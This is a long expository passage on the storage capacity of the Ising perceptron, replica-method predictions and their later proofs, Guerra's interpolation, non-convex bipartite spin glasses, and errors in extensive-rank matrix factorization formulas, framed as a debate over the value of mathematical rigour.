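Jeong Han Kim and James Roche proved in 1998 that the capacity is above some positive constant and below 0.9963. A year later Michel Talagrand proved in a different way that it is below 1, but did not give an explicit bound. *Ising perceptron capacity threshold*, an online table of known bounds, lists no upper bound better than 0.9963 until 2024.

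The bound of 2024 is the sphere argument of 1989 turned into a proof. Altschuler and Tikhomirov (2024), in *A Note on the Capacity of the Binary Perceptron*, observe that Gaussian patterns have no preferred direction, so one may rotate the ±1 vectors at random without changing the expected number of solutions. Each vector then lands in the solution region with probability equal to the region's share of the sphere. What had been missing in 1989 was a proof of Gardner's formula for that share, which Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi supplied in 2002. The formula is a minimum over q, so any q gives an upper bound, and q = 1/2 makes the integral equal to −1. The logarithm of the share, per weight, is then at most

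−α + (1 − log 2)/2.

This is below −log 2 when α exceeds (1 + log 2)/2 ≈ 0.8466. At α = 0.847 the margin is 0.0004. The paper gives 0.002, but this error does not affect the theorem.

The plain count gives 1 and this one gives 0.847 because rare sets of patterns inflate the plain average. With 100 weights and 83 patterns, the expected number of solutions is 2^17, about 131,000, although a typical set of patterns is close to having none. Restricting the average to patterns whose solution region has its typical size removes only some of the inflation.

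### The lower bound and the matching upper bound

To show that solutions exist below 0.833, Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, used the second-moment inequality. For any count X that is never negative,

P(X > 0) ≥ (E X)² / E(X²).

The inequality is useless when rare cases dominate the averages. Suppose X is 10 in most draws and a million in one draw out of a thousand. X is never zero, but the inequality guarantees only that it is nonzero with a probability of about 0.001. The number of solutions behaves this way. Every solution has to point somewhat towards every pattern, so the center of the solutions is away from the origin. The averages come mostly from patterns that put this center in an unusual place.

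Ding and Sun removed the problem by fixing the center first. They ran approximate message passing (AMP), an iterative algorithm that here estimates the average solution from the patterns. A few scalar equations describe its progress in large systems and lead to the same q and ψ as the replica calculation. Ding and Sun then treated the algorithm's steps as known and counted only solutions that have prescribed inner products with those steps. The expected number of these solutions grows like exp(N × entropy), with the entropy formula given above, so it is exponentially large for α just below 0.833.

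For the second moment, Ding and Sun had to compare pairs of solutions. A function S(λ) gives the growth rate of the number of pairs with similarity λ, relative to the square of the number of solutions. At λ = 0 the solutions have nothing in common beyond the center, and at λ = 1 they are identical. If S is negative everywhere else, no unusual kind of pair dominates the count and the second-moment inequality works. They checked this condition with ordinary numerical integration, which has no guaranteed error bounds, so they stated their theorem as conditional on it. It was still an assumption in the journal version (Ding and Sun, 2025).

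Their theorem also did not show that the probability of a solution approaches 1, only that it stays above zero. Changji Xu closed most of this gap for ±1 patterns in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019), by proving that the change from almost certainly solvable to almost certainly unsolvable happens within a vanishingly narrow range of α. A probability that stays above zero at one α therefore implies near certainty at any slightly smaller α. Shuta Nakajima and Nike Sun extended the result in 2023 to a wide class of patterns, including the Gaussian ones that Ding and Sun had used.

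The upper bound needed another idea because it requires counting all solutions, whereas a lower bound may ignore inconvenient ones. That count is intractable when the algorithm's whole history is fixed. In *Capacity Threshold for the Ising Perceptron*, Huang (2024) reversed the order by choosing the center first and then drawing random patterns subject to the equations that make it the center. These equations are linear in the patterns, so the patterns remain Gaussian and the expected number of solutions is again computable.

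Huang still had to show that anything very unlikely for these artificial patterns is also unlikely for real ones. His main step was to prove that real patterns almost never have two centers of the predicted type. If they had several, the same patterns could have come from several artificial constructions, one for each center. But AMP depends only on the patterns, so it can end near only one center, and Huang proved that it almost always finds the one he had put in.

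A second numerical condition remained, which is that a function S(λ₁, λ₂) is never positive. The parameters λ₁ and λ₂ group the candidate weight vectors by how their entries line up with the center, and S bounds the growth rate of the expected number of solutions in each group at α ≈ 0.833. S equals 0 at (1, 0), the group that matches the center itself. If the condition holds, the number of solutions at the threshold does not grow exponentially. Each further pattern halves the expected number, so any fixed increase in α leaves none. Huang showed that (1, 0) is a local maximum and plotted S as evidence that it is no higher elsewhere. In an April 2025 revision, he verified the other numerical requirements of his theorem with guaranteed error bounds but still assumed this one.

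### Checking the conditions by computer

The predicted capacity of 0.833 comes from a solution of two equations for q and ψ, and a second solution could have meant a different threshold. Ding and Sun already had a uniqueness result, but one of its steps relied on a numerical check. Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, gave a proof that needs no numerical computation. He combined the equations into one of the form A(ψ) = αB(ψ). As ψ grows, A rises from 0 towards 2/π, while B falls from 2/π towards 1/2, so the two sides cross exactly once if α/2 is less than 2/π, and never otherwise. The symmetric equations therefore have one solution for every α below 4/π, which is the wrong capacity from 1988, and none from there on. Nakajima used GPT-5 to work out intermediate steps and had to find and correct its errors.

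In *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (July 2026), Shmalo verified both conditions with ball arithmetic. This method represents each number as a ball, given by a center and a radius, that is guaranteed to contain the true value. Every operation makes the radius large enough to cover rounding and any uncertainty in the inputs. If the final ball lies entirely below zero, the computation proves that the quantity is negative for every input in the starting balls.

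For example, the procedure can prove that x(1 − x) is below 0.31 for all x between 0 and 1. Entering the whole interval gives only a bound of 1, because each factor can be as large as 1. With ten intervals of width 0.1, the largest bound is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which proves the claim. The main difficulty is that no subdivision can prove in this way that x(1 − x) is at most 0.25, because the function reaches 0.25 at x = 1/2 and any interval containing that point gives a slightly larger bound. Calculus is needed there. The slope at 1/2 is zero and the second derivative is negative throughout, so the function cannot rise above its value at 1/2.

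Both conditions have this difficulty, since S(λ) and S(λ₁, λ₂) reach zero and must not exceed it. Huang's condition also covers an infinite plane, and S approaches zero again along parts of it. Shmalo replaced λ₁ and λ₂ by two averages that measure the same alignment with the center, which can only take values in a bounded region. He covered most of the region with 3,321 cells and proved that S is negative on each. Around the maximum, he proved in 16,543 pieces that an upper bound for S curves downward along every outward ray. For Ding and Sun's condition, he used the second derivative near λ = 0 and a separate estimate near λ = 1. Thirteen further inequalities place the capacity between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600, an interval that Ding and Sun had already given without certified arithmetic.

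Ball arithmetic guarantees the computations but doesn't check the formulas entered. Shmalo reports two such errors, which he corrected before the final runs: a wrong sign in a second derivative and a faulty numerical integration rule that made the balls too small. A separate 30-digit calculation exposed the second error by giving a value outside the balls. Some constants for pairs of nearly identical solutions in Ding and Sun's 2018 preprint also failed the check, and Shmalo replaced that part of the argument. Two AI systems, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's Codex, did most of the work under his supervision.

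### What 37 years bought

Krauth and Mézard gave 0.83 in a ten-page paper, and the theorem gives the same value to nine digits. Someone who trusted them in 1989 would have had the right value without any of the later work. All the errors found along the way were in the proofs: the margin in the 0.847 bound, the constants in the 2018 preprint and the two formulas in the verification code. A physicist can fairly conclude that a short calculation with several independent checks was at least as reliable as any single draft of the long proof that confirmed it.

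That conclusion relies partly on hindsight. Only a year before, equally good physicists had used the same method and got a capacity 53% too high. A one-line count was enough to expose that error, but nothing so simple could have exposed a small one. If further levels of clusters had moved the capacity from 0.833 to 0.830, the simulations of 1997 would not have shown it, because their extrapolations ranged from 0.827 to 0.834. The proofs showed that a value that "might be exact" is exact, which no evidence available to physicists at the time could have done.

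The theorem also establishes convergence in probability, meaning that for any fixed tolerance, the chance that a random set of patterns has a capacity differing from 0.83308 by more than that tolerance goes to zero as N grows. This excludes the finite spread that the 1993 article had considered possible. By Nakajima and Sun's 2023 theorem, the same number holds for all patterns with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. Krauth and Mézard had already stated this without the restriction on tails, and Krauth and Manfred Opper had relied on it when they simulated Gaussian patterns instead of ±1 patterns.

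But the physicists predicted more than mathematicians have proved. Krauth and Mézard calculated how the capacity depends on the margin κ that g·w/√N must exceed. Raising κ makes the task stricter. At ten patterns per weight they predicted a margin of −1.508, and simulations gave −1.52 ± 0.02. The 2026 theorem covers only κ = 0. The entropy formula also predicts the number of solutions at every α below capacity, but mathematicians have proved it only for small α. Talagrand proved the first such result, and Bolthausen, Nakajima and colleagues extended it to other rules for accepting a pattern in *Gardner formula for Ising perceptron models at small densities*. The capacity does not determine whether an efficient algorithm can find the solutions.

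## The case that a proof shows what a result depends on

The proof of the binary perceptron's capacity did not change the predicted number. A defender of proofs can accept this and still value the proof, mainly because a theorem has to state its assumptions, and a reader can use them to see where the result may not hold.

Jaffe and Quinn (1993), in *Theoretical Mathematics*, compare the role of proof in mathematics to that of experiment in science. Proofs make claims reliable, and the search for a proof often turns up unexpected facts. Much of the essay, to which Atiyah and Friedan replied, is about the damage done when authors present speculation as established. Later researchers cannot tell which parts to trust, and they have little reason to fill the gaps because the first author has already taken the credit. Jaffe had experienced this himself. In 1973 the mathematicians Dobrushin and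 Minlos announced a proof that phase transitions occur in quantum field theory, a problem Jaffe was also working on. He and two colleagues returned to it only after two years had passed without a proof appearing, and they eventually found two proofs. Dobrushin and Minlos then retracted their announcement.

In many of the essay's examples the speculation was roughly right, so the damage came from not knowing what had been proved. Jaffe and Quinn accepted speculation but wanted authors to label it, for example by writing "conjecture" instead of "theorem" and "predict" instead of "show". They added in *Response to comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"* (1994) that they had not been addressing physicists doing physics.

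Replica papers mostly meet this standard, since their authors say which method they used. But knowing the method isn't enough for a reader to judge which results are reliable. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick used the replica method to derive their 1975 formula, which is correct at high temperature but wrong at low temperature.

According to Chatterjee, Talagrand and others turned physicists' detailed predictions about spin glasses into a "durable mathematical theory", with agreed central quantities and proofs that other people can reuse. Even the word "replica" acquired a plain meaning for mathematicians, a random configuration drawn with probability proportional to its weight in Z. Talagrand's modest opinion of his own theorem concerned a formula that physicists already believed, whereas Chatterjee is judging the theory that grew up around it. Parisi also remembers more doubt about the formula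 than Talagrand does. Mourrat (2024), in *An informal introduction to the Parisi formula*, quotes him recalling that the correct solution might have been more complex and that "it was difficult to conclude in a definite way".

### A path from independent spins to the full model

Guerra's interpolation, which gives one half of the proof of the Parisi formula, shows how a proof can isolate a condition that the result depends on. His paper *Broken Replica Symmetry Bounds in the Mean Field Spin Glass Model* treats clusters within clusters, but the version with a single overlap q takes only a few lines.

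The argument builds a path between two systems. At the start of the path, N spins do not interact at all, and each feels its own random field β√q xᵢ, where xᵢ is a standard Gaussian variable. This is the situation that the cavity method assumes. At the end of the path is the full Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model. At a point t between 0 and 1, each arrangement of the spins has the weight exp(H), with

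H = √t (β/√N) Σ gᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ + √(1 − t) β√q Σ xᵢσᵢ.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the couplings g grow from zero and the fields shrink to zero. Let φ(t) be the free energy, (1/N) E log Z, at t. The goal is to compute φ(1). At t = 0 the spins are independent, so φ(0) = log 2 + E log cosh(β√q x).

The next step is to differentiate φ. For a standard Gaussian variable g, integration by parts gives E[g f(g)] = E[f′(g)]. Applying this to every coupling and every field removes them from the derivative and leaves only overlaps. Let R be the overlap of two arrangements drawn independently at the same t with the same couplings and fields, and let E⟨·⟩ denote the average over all of these. The couplings contribute (β²/4)(1 − E⟨R²⟩), and the fading fields subtract (β²/2) q (1 − E⟨R⟩). Completing the square gives

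φ′(t) = (β²/4)(1 − q)² − (β²/4) E⟨(R − q)²⟩.

Integrating from t = 0 to t = 1 then gives

φ(1) = log 2 + E log cosh(β√q x) + (β²/4)(1 − q)² − (β²/4) ∫ E⟨(R − q)²⟩ dt.

The first three terms are the 1975 formula. The last term is minus a square, so the formula is an upper bound on the free energy for every choice of q. Montanari and Sen note that the bound holds for any number of spins, not only in the limit. At β = 2, for example, the bound is 1.693 at q = 0 and 1.750 at q = 1, and its lowest value is 1.585, at q ≈ 0.53.

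The interpolation also explains why the maximum over q in the replica calculation becomes a minimum once r drops below 1. Mourrat remarks that physicists give little reason for the switch except that the alternative makes no sense. In the interpolation, every q gives an upper bound, so the best bound is the minimum over q. Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives q = E tanh²(β√q x), the equation that Sherrington and Kirkpatrick used.

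The bound is exact in the limit only if the integral vanishes, which requires the overlap to settle at q along almost the whole path. This is the only doubtful step in the replica derivation that affects whether the 1975 formula is true. Thouless had suspected this step in 1975. The proof doesn't use the exchange of limits or the continuation to r = 0.

An earlier theorem supports the same conclusion. It concerns the square of each spin's average direction, averaged over all spins. Leonid Pastur and Mariya Shcherbina proved in 1991 that if this quantity stops varying from sample to sample as the system grows, the 1975 formula must be right. Chatterjee infers that because the formula is wrong at low temperature, the quantity must keep varying from sample to sample there, however large the system.

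Other models need one more condition. Suppose that the energies of two arrangements with overlap R have covariance Nξ(R) for some function ξ. (In the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model, with β absorbed into the energy, ξ(R) is β²R²/2.) The same calculation then produces, in place of the square, half the average of

ξ(R) − ξ(q) − ξ′(q)(R − q).

This is the height of the curve ξ above its tangent line at q. It is never negative if ξ is convex, meaning the curve bends upward everywhere. Guerra's bound for clusters within clusters requires convexity for the same reason, and Chatterjee lists it as a hypothesis of the theorem.

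### Two groups of spins

Convexity can fail as soon as there are two kinds of spin. In the bipartite model, there are two groups of N spins, and each spin interacts only with spins in the other group. A restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns to imitate its training data, has the same layout, with one layer of units for the data and one for hidden features. Mourrat notes that random couplings describe such a network only before it has learned anything.

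The interpolation now needs two numbers, q₁ and q₂, and there are two overlaps, R₁ and R₂, one for each group. Spins in the first group start with fields of size β√q₂ and spins in the second with fields of size β√q₁. The derivative of the free energy, still divided by N, is

φ′(t) = (β²/2)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) − (β²/2) E⟨(R₁ − q₁)(R₂ − q₂)⟩.

The square is now a product of two deviations, which can have either sign. If R₁ is 0.1 above q₁ and R₂ is 0.1 below q₂, the product is −0.01, and the last term raises the free energy instead of lowering it. The covariance function ξ is now proportional to xy, which is convex along the line x = y and concave along the line x + y = 1.

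The bound really is false here, and not merely harder to prove. For two groups, the replica-symmetric formula is

2 log 2 + E log cosh(β√q₁ x) + E log cosh(β√q₂ x) + (β²/2)(1 − q₁)(1 − q₂).

At β = 2, setting q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 1 gives 2.443, but the true free energy is at least 2.886. The true free energy equals 2 log 2 + β²/2 up to β = 1 and is convex in β, so it can't fall below its tangent line at β = 1, which reaches 2.886 at β = 2. Minimizing over q₁ and q₂ therefore gives the wrong free energy. The symmetric solution, q₁ = q₂ ≈ 0.53, is a minimum along the line q₁ = q₂ and a maximum in the direction perpendicular to it.

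In October 2025, Mourrat reported in *Spin glasses and the Parisi formula* that nobody yet knew the limit of the free energy in this model, or even whether it has one. Mathematicians had shown that several natural ways of extending the Parisi formula to two groups are all incorrect. They conjectured instead that the free energy solves a differential equation in β and some auxiliary fields. For a single group and a single overlap, the equation follows from an exact identity whose error term is the variance of R, and setting that variance to zero gives the 1975 formula again. The full conjecture replaces the single overlap with a hierarchy of overlaps.

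Mathematicians had also proved part of the conjecture for two groups. With the sign used here, the free energy cannot exceed the conjectured value in the limit. Any limit must also be the value of an explicit function at one of its stationary points, where all its derivatives vanish. This determines the limit at high temperature, where there is only one such point, but not always at low temperature, where there can be several.

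The physicists' calculations left the same question open. According to *Free energy of non-convex multi-species spin glasses with centered Ising spins* (Chen, Issa and Mourrat, June 2026), physicists usually state that the free energy is the value of a function at a stationary point, without saying which one to take if there are several. The paper gives a rule for choosing when the spins are ±1, in any number of groups, and there is no external magnetic field. The function depends on the overlaps and on the strengths of the random fields that those overlaps create. The new formula maximizes it over the fields and then minimizes over the overlaps, whereas the Parisi formula maximizes over the overlaps and then minimizes over the fields. The two give the same value when ξ is convex.

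The new formula also fails in some cases, again because a convexity property fails. The proof needs the free energy of the spins without couplings to be a convex function of the auxiliary fields (with the sign reversed). Chen and colleagues prove that this holds when each spin is equally likely to point up or down. It stops holding once an external field makes an isolated spin point one way more than about 79% of the time, and then the formula is false in general.

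Boursier and Mourrat (2026), in *Free energy of non-convex multi-species Ising spin glasses with external fields*, found a way around this in October. They sort the arrangements by how many spins point up in each group. Two groups of N spins allow only (N + 1)² combinations of these counts, too few to affect (1/N) log Z, so the combination with the largest contribution determines the free energy. With the counts fixed, the external field contributes the same amount to every arrangement and the convexity returns. The spins in each group are also interchangeable, and they use this to prove that the overlaps between two arrangements concentrate once one fixes how closely related the arrangements' clusters are.

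Other models of this kind were solved in the same months. *Free energy of non-convex multi-species spherical spin glasses* (Chen and Mourrat, 2026) treats spins that vary continuously on a sphere. *A formula for the free energy of non-convex vector spin glasses* (Chen, Ho and Issa, 2026) proves a formula for spins with several components. The formula involves a separate differential equation for each possible distribution of the spins. The original conjecture says that a single equation gives the same value, but this is still open in general.

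The bipartite model supports the case for proofs better than the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model does. Physicists' answer for it was incomplete at low temperature, although they did not publish a wrong value. One can carry out a replica calculation up to the list of stationary points without considering whether ξ is convex, but one has to consider it as soon as one tries to prove a bound.

### Why the right prior keeps overlaps together

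In the Bayes-optimal setting, a learner does not have to worry about overlaps that fail to settle. Barbier and Macris (2017), in *The adaptive interpolation method*, explain why with the problem of recovering a hidden vector s from a noisy matrix. The learner sees

wᵢⱼ = sᵢsⱼ/√n + √Δ zᵢⱼ,

where the z are standard Gaussian noise, and knows both the noise level Δ and the prior, the distribution from which the entries of s came. The Nishimori identities then hold, so the overlap of two draws from the learner's posterior, the distribution over candidates that remain plausible, behaves like the overlap of one draw with the truth.

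To get from these identities to concentration, suppose the learner also receives a very faint extra measurement of each entry, with signal strength ε. The derivative of the average free energy with respect to ε is half the average overlap with the truth. This overlap can only grow as the measurement improves, so the free energy is convex in ε. The free energy also barely varies between data sets when n is large, and because it is convex, its slope barely varies either, except near isolated kinks. The Nishimori identities then imply that the overlap itself barely varies, and the extra measurement can be so faint that it does not change the limit. Overlaps therefore concentrate at every noise level, whereas in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model without a field they do so only at high temperature.

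The same identities helped with bipartite models, which have two groups of spins. *High-temperature free energy for non-convex mean-field spin glasses with Mattis interactions* (2026) mentions exact formulas that mathematicians had already obtained for those bipartite models in which the identities hold.

A wrong prior breaks the identities even with only one unknown. Let s be a Gaussian number with variance 1, which the learner measures with noise of variance 1. With the right prior, the best estimate of s is half the measurement. The product of two posterior draws then averages 0.5, and so does the product of one draw and s. A learner who believes that s has variance 4 will estimate 0.8 times the measurement, and the two averages become 1.28 and 0.8.

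In the matrix problem, a wrong prior can lead all the way back to a spin glass. Suppose that every entry of s is zero, so that the matrix contains nothing but noise, while the learner is certain that each entry is +1 or −1. The posterior then gives each candidate x a weight proportional to

exp( (1/√(nΔ)) Σ zᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ ).

This is exactly the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model with β = 1/√Δ. When Δ is below 1, the learner's posterior is in the low-temperature phase, where overlaps take many values and the replica-symmetric formula is wrong. A learner with the right prior would put all its posterior weight on the zero vector.

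Replica symmetry can still hold under a wrong prior, as it does when training with a convex loss. But the general argument for concentration no longer applies, so the symmetry needs a separate justification in each case. People who fit real data rarely know the true prior, so they usually can't rely on the general argument.

### What physicists already knew

Physicists can reply that none of these conditions was news to them. Barbier and Macris themselves say that physicists already knew that concentration of the overlap implies the replica-symmetric formula. The Nishimori identities carry the name of a physicist, Hidetoshi Nishimori, who found them in spin glasses. And the stability condition of de Almeida and Thouless dates from 1978. In a magnetic field of strength h, it becomes

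β² E sech⁴(β√q x + h) ≤ 1,

with h added in the equation for q as well.

Fabio Toninelli proved in 2002 that the symmetric formula fails wherever this condition fails. The converse, that the formula holds wherever the condition holds, stayed open in a uniform field until Lopatto proved it for every temperature and field strength in *Replica symmetry up to the de Almeida–Thouless line in the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model* (2026). Lopatto starts from the Parisi formula, which reduces the question to whether a certain function of one variable is lowest at q, and checks the whole range from 0 to 1, not only near q. So the boundary that physicists calculated in 1978 is exactly right. This is the best piece of evidence for their reply, because they had predicted the conditions as well as the formula.

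The same test is less reliable in other models. Aukosh Jagannath and Ian Tobasco conjectured that a generalized version of it identifies the symmetric phase in models where spins also interact in groups of three or more. Mourrat and Schertzer disproved this in *On the local nature of the de Almeida-Thouless line* (February 2026), with counterexamples that add a strong interaction of this kind to the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model.

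Suppose, for example, that the added energy comes from triples of spins, with 18 times the variance of the original energy, and that there is no magnetic field. At β = 0.5, the quantity that must not exceed 1 is β² = 0.25, the same as without the triples, because the test at q = 0 depends only on the second derivative of ξ at zero overlap, and a cubic term contributes nothing to it. The symmetric solution passes the test easily, but its entropy is log 2 − 1.1875, or about −0.49, and spins of ±1 cannot have negative entropy.

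A physicist would have caught this example with the entropy check, as in the binary perceptron. Mourrat and Schertzer also construct subtler cases, just past the transition, where replica symmetry is broken even though the symmetric formula has a single lowest point, which is strictly stable.

Mathematicians proposed the false criterion, so its failure does not count against the physicists' judgement. But it shows how much informal knowledge of the conditions depends on knowing which check suits which model. The stability test settles the question when spins interact in pairs within a single group, but it can miss the transition completely when they also interact in threes. Two specialists in these models had expected it to work in that case too.

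## Unnoticed assumptions in matrix factorization and in Gaussian models of data

Physicists have also misjudged a condition in their own calculations. In matrix factorization, a step that had worked many times before gave a wrong formula, which other researchers built on for years.

The data are an m × p matrix Y. Each entry is a noisy measurement of the same entry of Z = FX/√n, where F (m × n) and X (n × p) are both unknown. In dictionary learning, for example, each column of Y is one data sample, the columns of F are basic patterns, and X records how much of each pattern a sample contains. If n is small and fixed, physicists have exact formulas for the best achievable error, and mathematicians have proved them. The hard case is extensive rank, where n grows in proportion to m and p.

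### The 2016 conjecture

Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues (2016), in *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization*, conjectured an exact formula for this case in the Bayes-optimal setting. They had presented parts of it in 2013. Suppose that the entries of F and X have variance 1 and the noise is Gaussian with variance Δ. Let q_F and q_X be the overlaps of the learner's best estimates with the true matrices. The formula treats each entry of X as a single number seen through Gaussian noise at signal strength

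s = (m/n) q_F / (Δ + 1 − q_F q_X),

and treats each entry of F in the same way, with p/n in place of m/n and the overlaps exchanged in the numerator. If F is known, then q_F = 1, and for Δ = 1 this is Guo and Verdú's formula for noisy linear measurements, which mathematicians proved in 2016. The conjecture extended that formula to the case where both factors are unknown.

Kabashima and colleagues called their results conjectures and explained why they expected them to be exact. The replica and cavity methods gave the same equations, which they considered an important cross-check. Replica symmetry could not break, because the setting was Bayes-optimal. Mathematicians had also proved many earlier predictions from the same methods, including some about error-correcting codes and random logic puzzles. Kabashima and colleagues expected a proof to follow the cavity derivation.

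Kabashima and colleagues also listed their assumptions. The replica calculation needed averages to represent typical data sets, the two limits to be interchangeable, and replica symmetry to hold. The cavity calculation needed the separate pieces of evidence about each unknown to be nearly independent. They admitted that this independence is obvious for loop-free networks of dependencies, and that the network in this problem is very far from loop-free. They relied on the problem's resemblance to noisy linear measurement, where the corresponding result is a theorem. But in that problem F is known, and each measurement has its own independent row of F. In matrix factorization, all the entries in a row of Y depend on the same unknown row of F, and all the entries in a column depend on the same unknown column of X.

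### The correlations that were missing

*Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising* (Maillard et al., 2022) showed that the formula is only an approximation. Three of its four authors, Florent Krzakala, Marc Mézard and Lenka Zdeborová, had also written the original paper.

They traced the error in the replica derivation to an assumption missing from the 2016 list, that all the entries of Z are jointly Gaussian. Each entry is a sum of n independent products, so by the central limit theorem any fixed number of entries are close to jointly Gaussian. But Z has m × p entries, and the theorem does not cover a number of variables that grows this fast. For example, if n is 1,000 and Z is 2,000 × 2,000, the rank of Z is at most 1,000, whereas a matrix of independent Gaussian entries of that size has rank 2,000.

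The missing correlations involve four entries at a time, such as the four where two rows of Z cross two columns. Any two different entries of Z are uncorrelated, so if the entries were jointly Gaussian, the product of these four would average zero. It actually averages 1/n. For n = 1,000 this is only 0.001, but the number of such rectangles grows like n⁴, and together these correlations change the matrix substantially. When m = p = n, the sum of the fourth powers of the singular values (the factors by which Z stretches space along its main directions) is about 3n³, whereas for independent Gaussian entries it would be 2n³.

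Maillard and colleagues expanded the free energy in a power series to find out what the old calculation had left out. They multiplied the term that couples the unknowns by a number η, held the mean and variance of every unknown fixed, expanded around η = 0, and set η = 1 at the end. The unknowns are independent at η = 0, which makes each order of the series computable. Up to order η², each term involves only one entry of the data table. The equations at that order are exactly those that the 2016 message-passing algorithm satisfies once it has converged.

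The next order is easiest to see in the symmetric version of the problem, where the data are a noisy copy of XXᵀ/√n and X has m rows and n columns. Let g_μν be the gap between the observed entry in row μ and column ν and its current estimate, divided by the noise variance. At order η³ the series contains the products

g_μν g_νρ g_ρμ,

summed over all triangles of three different rows. Each triangle contributes little, but there are so many that the sum grows as fast as the rest of the free energy. Its size is proportional to (m/n)^(3/2), so it is negligible only when m is much smaller than n. With two different factors, entries link rows only to columns, so there are no triangles, and the first correction comes from the rectangles at order η⁴. Maillard and colleagues conjecture that the full series is exact, but they calculated only these first terms.

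### An exactly solvable case

The symmetric problem has an exact solution when the entries of X and the noise are both Gaussian and the aim is only to recover XXᵀ, a task called denoising. The distribution of XXᵀ is then the same in every rotated coordinate system, and the free energy reduces to an integral over rotations. The physicist A. Matytsin found the limit of this integral in 1994, and Alice Guionnet and Ofer Zeitouni proved his result in 2002. Another algorithm keeps the eigenvectors of the data and shrinks the eigenvalues by a suitable amount. When Maillard and colleagues ran it on matrices with 3,000 rows, its error matched the exact minimum, which is smaller than the minimum predicted by the 2016 formula.

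A small calculation shows how a learner can do better than the formula allows. Let m = n, and let the noise variance be 1, the same as the variance of each hidden entry. For this case the formula implies that the learner can do no better than estimate each entry separately, by halving the observed value, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5. A better estimate of the entry in row μ and column ν is

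(4/9) Y_μν + (1/9) Σ_ρ Y_μρ Y_ρν / √m,

where the sum runs over all the other rows ρ. Each product in the sum has a correlation of order 1/√n with the hidden entry, too weak to be of use alone, but there are about n of them. The error of this estimate is 4/9, or 0.444. The supposed minimum was therefore at least an eighth too high.

C. Schmidt's 2018 doctoral thesis was the first to use the Gaussian case to show that the 2016 formula is not exact. Maillard and colleagues write that they had noticed the flaw in 2017. Schmidt tried to repair the replica calculation by adding the missing correlations, but the result was still not exact. Two 2021 papers on multilayer networks still relied on essentially the same approximation.

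### Why two derivations agreed on a wrong answer

The agreement between the replica and cavity methods gave false reassurance because both left out the same correlations. The replica calculation treated the entries of Z as jointly Gaussian, and the cavity calculation treated the evidence from different entries as independent. Detecting a shared omission like this requires knowing what each calculation assumes, and the Gaussian assumption was not listed among the assumptions.

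Replica symmetry, the assumption that physicists usually worry about, was not the problem. When the rank is a fixed number k, a k × k matrix of overlaps describes the state of the system, but this matrix grows if the rank grows with the dimensions. Maillard and colleagues suspect that the right description is then an entire distribution of eigenvalues. Showing that each overlap settles at one value does not solve the problem if a few overlaps are not enough to determine the free energy.

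The methods' track record did not reveal the problem either. One reason for confidence in 2016 was that some of their earlier predictions had since been proved, but none of those predictions involved a product of two large unknown matrices.

This episode supports both sides of the debate about rigor. Physicists found the error, partly by comparing the formula with a solvable case, which is how they say they guard against such errors. It did not come to light through a failed attempt at proof. But the solvable case was so reliable because mathematicians had proved the formula for the integral over rotations. That proof was eleven years old when Kabashima and his co-authors presented their first results, so someone could have made the comparison at the start. Simulating the message-passing algorithm would not have settled the matter, because the claim was about the best possible estimate.

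### Where the old equations seem to be right

Finding a replacement has been difficult. In 2021 Jean Barbier and Nicolas Macris derived a replica formula whose unknown is a distribution of eigenvalues. It may be exact for Gaussian noise, but they gave no numerical solution for the cases of interest. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025) calls Barbier and Macris's attempt and Schmidt's promising but either inaccurate or impossible to compute, and finds similar limitations in the power series of Maillard and colleagues.

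In 2024, Guilhem Semerjian conjectured a simpler answer, that the best achievable error is the same for every distribution of the entries of X with mean 0 and variance 1. This would make the Gaussian solution correct for all of them. His evidence was that no estimator built from polynomials of degree up to 3 in the data can beat the eigenvalue-shrinking algorithm in the limit of large matrices. To extend this to all estimators, he had to let the degree go to infinity after the size of the matrix, and he noted that this exchange of limits could fail at a phase transition.

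In *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024) proved that the conjecture fails when the entries take discrete values and the noise is weak enough. They argued that if every entry of X is +1 or −1, the data can reveal at most log 2 of information per entry, whereas in the Gaussian case the information grows without limit as the noise gets weaker. Once the Gaussian value exceeds log 2, it can't be correct for entries of ±1.

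The rest of their picture is a conjecture, which they support with Monte Carlo simulations. At high noise, the Gaussian solution appears to hold for ±1 entries too. At some lower noise level there is an abrupt transition, below which a learner with unlimited computing time can exploit the fact that the entries are ±1. There the simulations match the old equations, which Ayaka Sakata and Yoshiyuki Kabashima first derived with replicas and other researchers later dismissed as incorrect. The proposed formula for the information is the smaller of the Gaussian value and the value from the old equations.

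These simulations used matrices X with at most 60 rows, so Barbier and colleagues had to account for finite-size effects. With 20 rows and 10 columns, the simulated information levels off at 0.583 per entry instead of log 2 ≈ 0.693. The gap arises because reordering the columns of X or reversing their signs doesn't change XXᵀ, so it is impossible to tell from the data which version is the true one. There are 2¹⁰ × 10! versions, which accounts for 0.110 per entry and brings the total to 0.693. Corrections this large would hide a small error in the location of the transition.

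The Gaussian test case had therefore misled researchers in a second way. It correctly refuted the claim that the old equations were exact in general. But researchers had tested the equations only on Gaussian entries, where the second phase never appears, and this one exactly solvable case could not justify their conclusion that the equations were wrong everywhere.

Barbier and colleagues derived the earlier replica equations in a new way, applying the cavity method to one row of X and a simplified description to all the others. They take the agreement as a sign that both derivations are valid in the low-noise phase. The simulations are better evidence, because the two derivations may leave out the same thing, as happened in 2016.

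*High-Dimensional Learning Dynamics of Attention-Indexed Models* (2026) describes extensive-rank denoising as still largely open outside the rotationally symmetric case. *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples* (2024) reduces the analysis of a wide network to that symmetric case, and *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) applies related replica calculations to networks with several layers.

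### Gaussian substitutes for data

Theorists of learning often make a different Gaussian assumption, called Gaussian equivalence, and they usually state it. They replace the data with Gaussian data that have the same means and covariances, because many calculations are only possible for Gaussian data.

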